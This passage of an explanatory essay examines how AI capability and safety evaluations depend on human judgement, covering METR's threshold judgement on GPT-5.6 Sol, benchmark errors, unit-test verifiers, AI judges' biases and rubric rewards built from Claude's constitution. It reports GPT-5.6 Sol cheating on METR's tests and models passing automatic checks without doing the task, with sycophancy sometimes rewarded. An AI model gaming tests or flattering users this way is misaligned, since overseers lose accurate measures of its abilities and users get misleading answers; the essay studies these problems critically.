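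AI companies' safety policies contain similar thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes levels of dangerous capability, and OpenAI uses test results to help decide whether a model has reached one. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It couldn't base this judgement on any of the three time horizons, so it relied on other scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

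Suppose two experts had to set the time horizon that counts as "fully automated AI research", and one chose 40 hours and the other 200. An estimate of 11.3 hours would be below both thresholds, and one of 270 hours would be above both. At 71 hours, the experts would disagree. The verdict would depend on where they set the threshold and on how the testers counted cheating, which would change the estimate.

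The Angoff method has two advantages over this kind of judgement. It leaves a record of every estimate, so an outsider can see that judges A and B disagreed most about the moderate questions. The judges have also usually met people who were barely competent, and a board can follow new recruits after they pass. Nobody has yet worked with a model that is barely able to automate AI research, so experts have less experience to draw on. A mistake may also matter more with AI, because if a coding test wrongly rejects good solutions, a company may think that a dangerous model is safely below a threshold.

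The company being evaluated can also influence who hears about a judgement. For example, METR's agreement with OpenAI required OpenAI to approve METR's post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the review didn't change its conclusions. Still, it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Do large differences survive?

People who use benchmarks can reply that these choices matter only when models are close in ability. If one model is much better than another, it should score higher with any reasonable set of questions, answer key or scoring rule.

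FrontierMath supports this reply. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, correcting the errors raised all models' scores but left the rankings much the same. Someone who used the faulty version to choose the best model would usually have chosen well.

The broken tasks also can't explain all the progress on SWE-bench Pro, where the best score rose by 57 percentage points in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and models went from failing all of them to passing all of them, that would account for only 30 points. At least 27 points must have come from sound tasks, though models may have remembered the solutions to some of them. This argument is weaker for SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen by only 6 points in six months. Those 6 points amount to 30 problems, fewer than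 the 31 nearly impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved.

Leading models often have similar scores. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to distinguish the models clearly. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a 100-question benchmark, two equally good models with true success rates of about 80 per cent would typically differ by about 5 or 6 points by chance, if their errors were independent.

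GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon doesn't fit the reply, because it shows that the choice of scoring rule can create a large difference between models as well as hide a small one. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol's estimate is more than twenty times as high, which would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

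On ARC-AGI-3, a comparison between two models depends on whether both use the same harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent at maximum effort and Sol scored 7.8, so Astra's lead doesn't depend on OpenAI's settings. Comparisons with other models are less certain. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95 per cent with Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16. If both figures cover the same games, changing the harness raised Opus 5's score by more than the gap between Astra and Sol. Even on the Standard harness, Opus 5's official score is higher than Astra's at low effort but lower than Astra's at medium effort.

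The reply is also weaker for safety than for ability. Reasoning benchmarks mostly rank models similarly, so it seldom matters much which one is used, but bias benchmarks often give conflicting rankings. A model could lead by a wide margin on one bias benchmark and do badly on another.

A stable ranking still can't settle questions about a particular group or level. In the example with questions about words and shapes, changing the mix would leave most pupils in roughly the same order but reverse whether girls or boys do better on average. Changing a test can also change whether a pupil reaches a pass mark or a model reaches a safety threshold. Correcting FrontierMath raised the models' scores without changing the models, so a rule triggered by a fixed score could have started to apply to a model that was no more capable than before.

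## Do automatic checks, AI judges and written rules remove the human judgement?

Developers can use automatic scoring to train models as well as to benchmark finished ones. This reduces their dependence on human ratings, which can reward flattery and answers that only look right. A program can check the answers, another language model can grade them, or developers can write rules for what a good answer should contain.

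### Rewards from a program

A verifier is a program that checks answers automatically. In the simplest kind of training, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes passing answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, the verifier may compare the final number with a stored answer. For a programming task, it runs unit tests, which check the code's outputs for particular inputs. For a formal proof, a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

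An automatic verifier applies the same check whoever wrote the answer, but a person decided what it checks. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer by a bad method, and a verifier that checks only the answer will give full marks. A proof checker examines every step, but somebody first has to translate the statement into formal language. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator forgets to require primes, a model can prove the formal statement in one line, and the checker will accept the proof because it is valid, even though the statement is not Goldbach's conjecture.

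Unit tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a faulty program can pass. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's programs are correct, 5 per cent are wrong but pass the tests, and 85 per cent fail. We can calculate the effect of training with the formula for RLHF, using a reward of 1 for passing, 0 for failing, and β = 4. The last column shows the results if, before training, the developer adds tests that catch four-fifths of the wrong programs that had passed.

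| Programs | Before training | After training on the original tests | After training on the stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 60% | 79% |
| Wrong but pass the tests used | 5% | 30% | 8% |
| Fail the tests used | 85% | 9% | 13% |

With the original tests, training makes the model much better at programming but also makes undetected faults six times as common. Correct programs and wrong ones that pass get the same reward, so the ratio between them stays at two to one however long training continues. Running the same tests again wouldn't help, because they miss the same faults every time.

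Models find ways to pass a check without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. If a model does this during training and nobody notices, it gets the same reward as for honest work. Tests can also reject correct work, as some in SWE-bench did, and a model trained on such tests may learn to guess what the tester had in mind.

Many qualities are hard to check with a program. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out that older automatic measures of text can miss its meaning or give a different score because the phrasing changed. A program can easily count an essay's spelling mistakes, but it can't judge whether the argument is persuasive. A developer who rewards only what a program can check has therefore decided, perhaps unintentionally, not to reward persuasiveness.

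### Language models as judges

An AI judge can grade qualities that a verifier can't. The developer gives a language model an answer and a rubric and asks for a score, or gives it two answers and asks which is better. AI judges that score single answers are often called autograders.

AI judges have biases too. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that they tend to give higher grades to answers from models of their own family, and that they can favour longer answers, a particular style or certain keywords. Dev and colleagues add that the order of the answers can affect the result. Judges can also favour agreement more than people do, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with commercial models.

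Order effects are the easiest to remove. If a judge chooses answer A 70 per cent of the time when A comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second, the developer can show the answers in both orders and use the average, 60 per cent. Swapping the order doesn't remove a bias towards long answers, because their length stays the same. Using a judge from a different model family may prevent it from favouring its own family's answers, but judges from both families may rate long answers higher.

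AI judges are also inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that judges gave the same work different scores on different runs, and that in the worst cases the scores were almost arbitrary. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. The judge then gives the most probable score, even if another was nearly as probable, so the setting can hide the judge's uncertainty without making the score more accurate.

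AISI proposes a statistical method for measuring a judge's tastes while using it to compare models. For answers that either pass or fail, a simple version might be

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂F + β₃AF

P is the probability that an answer passes. A is 1 if an AI judge graded the answer and 0 if a person did. F is 1 if the answer came from a model in the judge's own family and 0 otherwise. β₁ measures how lenient the judge is in general, β₂ measures how much better people rate its family's answers, and β₃ measures the extra credit the judge gives those answers.

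Suppose people pass 50 per cent of other models' answers and 60 per cent of answers from the judge's model family, while the judge passes 55 per cent and 73 per cent respectively. People also prefer the family's answers, so only part of the judge's preference looks like favouritism. Here β₂ and β₃ are both about 0.4, so people's preference accounts for about half of the judge's preference.

AISI uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of a single figure, and this helps when there are few human grades. The method can also handle scores out of ten or counts of mistakes. But β₁ only measures how much more lenient the judge is than the human graders, and it would be just as large if the judge were right and the humans were too strict.

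### Testing judges against experts

Dev and colleagues compared autograders with experts on four kinds of work: 235 school essays, 48 answers to biology questions, replies to harmful requests, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. They measured the average difference between the autograder's and the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale. The table shows GPT-4.1's results with the original rubric and with a version that a language model had rewritten to be more detailed and structured. Dashes mean that no non-experts graded the work.

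| Work | GPT-4.1, original rubric | GPT-4.1, rewritten rubric | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13% | 13% | 16% |
| Biology answers | 12% | 13% | 19% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 10% | 44% | – |
| DNA-ordering records | 4% | 13% | – |

Experts had graded the essays from 1 to 6, so an error of 13 per cent is about two-thirds of a point. Rewriting the rubric made little difference to the error on essays but more than quadrupled it on harmful requests, so a designer's wording can matter a great deal even if the judge stays the same. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, generally did no better than the original rubric.

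GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the non-experts, and Dev and colleagues estimate that it took less than a thousandth of the time and money. But only three non-experts graded each kind of work. On biology, GPT-4.1 led by about 5 percentage points in a simple comparison. In the researchers' most cautious analysis, it led by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the autograders they tested were OpenAI models that are no longer among the strongest, so newer ones may do better.

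Dev and colleagues treated the experts' scores as correct, although they warn that human graders make mistakes. For the harmful requests, three people scored each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 1, and the researchers added the scores. They took a middle total to mean that the reply was partly harmful, but a total of 2 could also mean that two people thought it was plainly harmful and the third thought it was harmless. An autograder that agreed with the majority would give the reply a 3, and the researchers would count this as an error of a third of the scale.

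### When more than one rating is reasonable

A yes-or-no question can hide the same problem. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, and a response set, where she picks every option she thinks is reasonable. If raters find more than one option reasonable, the rating is indeterminate.

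Suppose 100 people rate whether two comments are toxic.

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Think only "toxic" is reasonable | 40 | 40 |
| Think both answers are reasonable, but choose "not toxic" if forced | 60 | 0 |
| Think only "not toxic" is reasonable | 0 | 60 |
| Forced choices for "toxic" | 40% | 40% |
| Find "toxic" reasonable | 100% | 40% |

Both comments get the same forced choices, so a developer who has only those would label both "not toxic". An AI judge that called the first comment toxic would count as wrong, even though all 100 people find that answer reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't in general be recovered from forced choices, even if raters never make mistakes. The exception is when the options cover every combination of answers that raters might find reasonable. Here, adding a "maybe" option for people who find both answers reasonable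 would be enough.

People and language models may resolve such cases differently. If people tend to choose "not toxic" when unsure and a judge tends to choose "toxic", the developer may reject that judge, even if it understands the comments well, in favour of one that merely shares people's habit. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected using response sets.

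The 31 per cent figure is the largest difference, and it depends on how the researchers define good performance. Response sets also don't determine which comments a site should remove. It could remove comments that at least half of its raters would accept calling toxic, or set the cutoff at 80 per cent. Guerdan and colleagues describe the cutoff as a policy decision.

Better ratings needn't cost more. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with a full set of options was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings per item without the full set. Forcing raters to choose sometimes did more harm than raters' random mistakes, which usually worry developers more.

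### AI in exam marking

If agreement with people isn't enough to validate an AI judge of chatbots, it isn't enough to validate an AI exam marker either. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson explains that an exam board might want AI to predict examiners' marks, complement their judgement, copy it with all its flaws, or improve on it. High agreement with examiners is good evidence for a system meant to predict their marks. But a system meant to improve on examiners should sometimes disagree with them, and the board would need other evidence that the system was right when it did.

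How developers build a marking system affects which biases it can have. If they train it only on human marks, it can learn the examiners' biases. If they give a general-purpose language model instructions but no marked scripts, it can't learn bias from those examiners, but it can have biases from its original training text. A general-purpose model trained further on human marks can have both kinds. Older systems that score features such as sentence length are easier to inspect, but their designers have to choose those features.

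An examiner can explain a mark, and a pupil who disagrees can ask for a review. Ofqual worries that explanations of AI marks may be unreliable or unavailable, which would make the marks harder to challenge. Williamson adds that methods for explaining what a language model did can mislead, and that having people check every mark would cancel much of the saving. She also warns that pupils might learn to write for the machine, and that exams might measure a narrower range of qualities.

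Ofqual considers AI nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking. Its head, Ian Bauckham, acknowledged in a speech that AI can cut costs and increase accuracy in the qualifications system, but said that as a marker it makes mistakes, reflects biases and can go beyond the rules people set in cases they hadn't anticipated (Dyson, 2026, *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

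RAND recommends using autograders in place of non-experts, or alongside them, but the two organisations are considering different uses. A researcher comparing two AI systems on hundreds of answers can tolerate an error of two-thirds of a point on each answer, because the random part of the error mostly cancels out in the average. When a pupil is marked on one essay, the error isn't averaged out. The examiner should also be a trained expert, so it isn't enough for an autograder to match untrained graders.

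### A constitution turned into a reward

Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic calls its main document for this a constitution. In constitutional training, a language model uses the written principles to compare or revise answers, so developers need fewer human labels. But principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" can conflict, and the document may not specify how to weigh them.

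Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made those weights explicit. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into a rubric with 329 items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty. Many items rarely applied in their experiments, so they used 89 of them. They then built and used a reward as follows:

1. A language model writes several answers to each prompt.
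2. The same model scores every answer on each rubric item and also ranks the answers, using the constitution as a guide.
3. The researchers find the item weights that best predict the rankings. An answer's reward is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the item's weight.
4. They change any weights they disagree with.
5. They choose the answer with the highest reward for each prompt in a separate set and train the model to imitate it.

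Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.8 for fulfilling the request, 0.6 for overstating certainty and 1 for sycophancy, while a candid answer scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0. If the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.3. Researchers can change the weight on sycophancy to −0.5 without collecting new labels, and the candid answer then has the higher total, 1.3 to 0.5.

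In the experiment, the rankings by one of the three models, Gemma, gave sycophancy a positive weight, although Claude's constitution discourages it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Replacing human raters with an AI and a written rule therefore didn't reliably remove the incentive to flatter. Gemma's positive weight may reflect some other quality of sycophantic answers that the rubric missed, rather than a preference for flattery itself, but training on the reward would still have encouraged those answers.

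Gaebler and colleagues tested the effect of changing the weight by asking models to rate a piece of writing out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The stronger the penalty for sycophancy, the smaller the difference between the two ratings. The difference shrank for all three models, and for arguments as well as for the poems and mathematical solutions in the training data. Some difference remained even with a large penalty, partly because the judge sometimes rated sycophantic answers as less sycophantic than they were.

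They studied gender discrimination differently, by deliberately adding bias to the labels. A model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. When a label didn't fit the stereotype, the researchers reversed it with a certain probability. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained with them, which also gave more stereotyped film recommendations. The recommendations of models trained with the rubric reward changed little.

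The rubric limited the bias because no item recorded whether men or women benefited from different treatment. One item measured whether a model treated comparable men and women differently, so the reward could penalise that difference, but it couldn't directly favour recommending nursing to women. A stereotype could still enter through other items that correlated with it. The experiment also doesn't show that a rubric would remove a subtler bias that nobody had inserted and so nobody was looking for.

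Leaving a behaviour out of the rubric also causes problems, because nobody can then adjust its weight, and training may encourage it if it often accompanies something the rubric rewards. Gaebler and colleagues chose from fixed sets of answers, so they didn't test whether a model in longer reinforcement learning would learn to exploit the rubric.

Their method leaves the developer to choose a model's priorities, including its political position. Increasing the weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful but also more harmful. By changing two other weights, the researchers could move the models from liberal answers towards conservative ones, so a developer can use the method to set a political position more precisely.

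### Asking the public to write the rules

People other than the developer can write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI*, their account of the project, reports 1,127 proposals and 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

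Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on BBQ. Better reasoning, which BBQ results partly reflect, is unlikely to explain this difference because the models did about equally well on the other tests.

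The organisers still made many of the decisions. They chose to ask only Americans, removed some proposals, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest in a form suitable for training. They also favoured proposals with support from both main opinion groups among the voters. This prevents a majority from imposing a rule that a large minority rejects, but it leaves out the disputed questions, where it matters most who decides.

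Anthropic still writes Claude's rules. In 2024 it added a principle from the public project, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. But the company itself wrote the constitution that Gaebler and colleagues used, which it published in January 2026.

### Is the judgement only in a different place?

All these methods move human judgement from the rater to whoever writes the test, the judge's instructions or the rubric, rather than removing it. This can still be worthwhile. Thousands of raters may each apply a slightly different idea of helpfulness without recording it. If a developer writes down one idea and its weights, outsiders can read it, point out a mistake and calculate what correcting it would change, as they can with a published jury in jury learning.

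If a company publishes its constitution but keeps its reward private, outsiders can dispute what the company intends but not what it actually rewards. Someone who read only Claude's constitution would have expected any reward based on it to discourage sycophancy, and would have been wrong about Gemma's reward. They would have needed to see the fitted weights or test the model's behaviour to find the mistake.

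A written rule doesn't guarantee consistent treatment, because an AI judge may apply it differently from one run to the next. A proof checker applies its rules the same way every time, but few qualities can be defined that exactly. A single rule is also easier to exploit than many raters with different tastes, because a model that finds a weakness in the rule can exploit it every time.

Whether a written rule is an improvement therefore depends partly on what happens when it is wrong. One teacher in Brimi's study failed an essay mainly because it used the word "you". If one of a board's hundred examiners does this, about 1 per cent of the pupils who use the word will fail because of it, and most of them will never learn why. If the board puts the same rule in its rubric, every pupil who uses the word may fail. But if the board publishes the rubric, any of them can see the rule and object,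 and the board can correct the mistake for everyone by deleting one line and marking the essays again.
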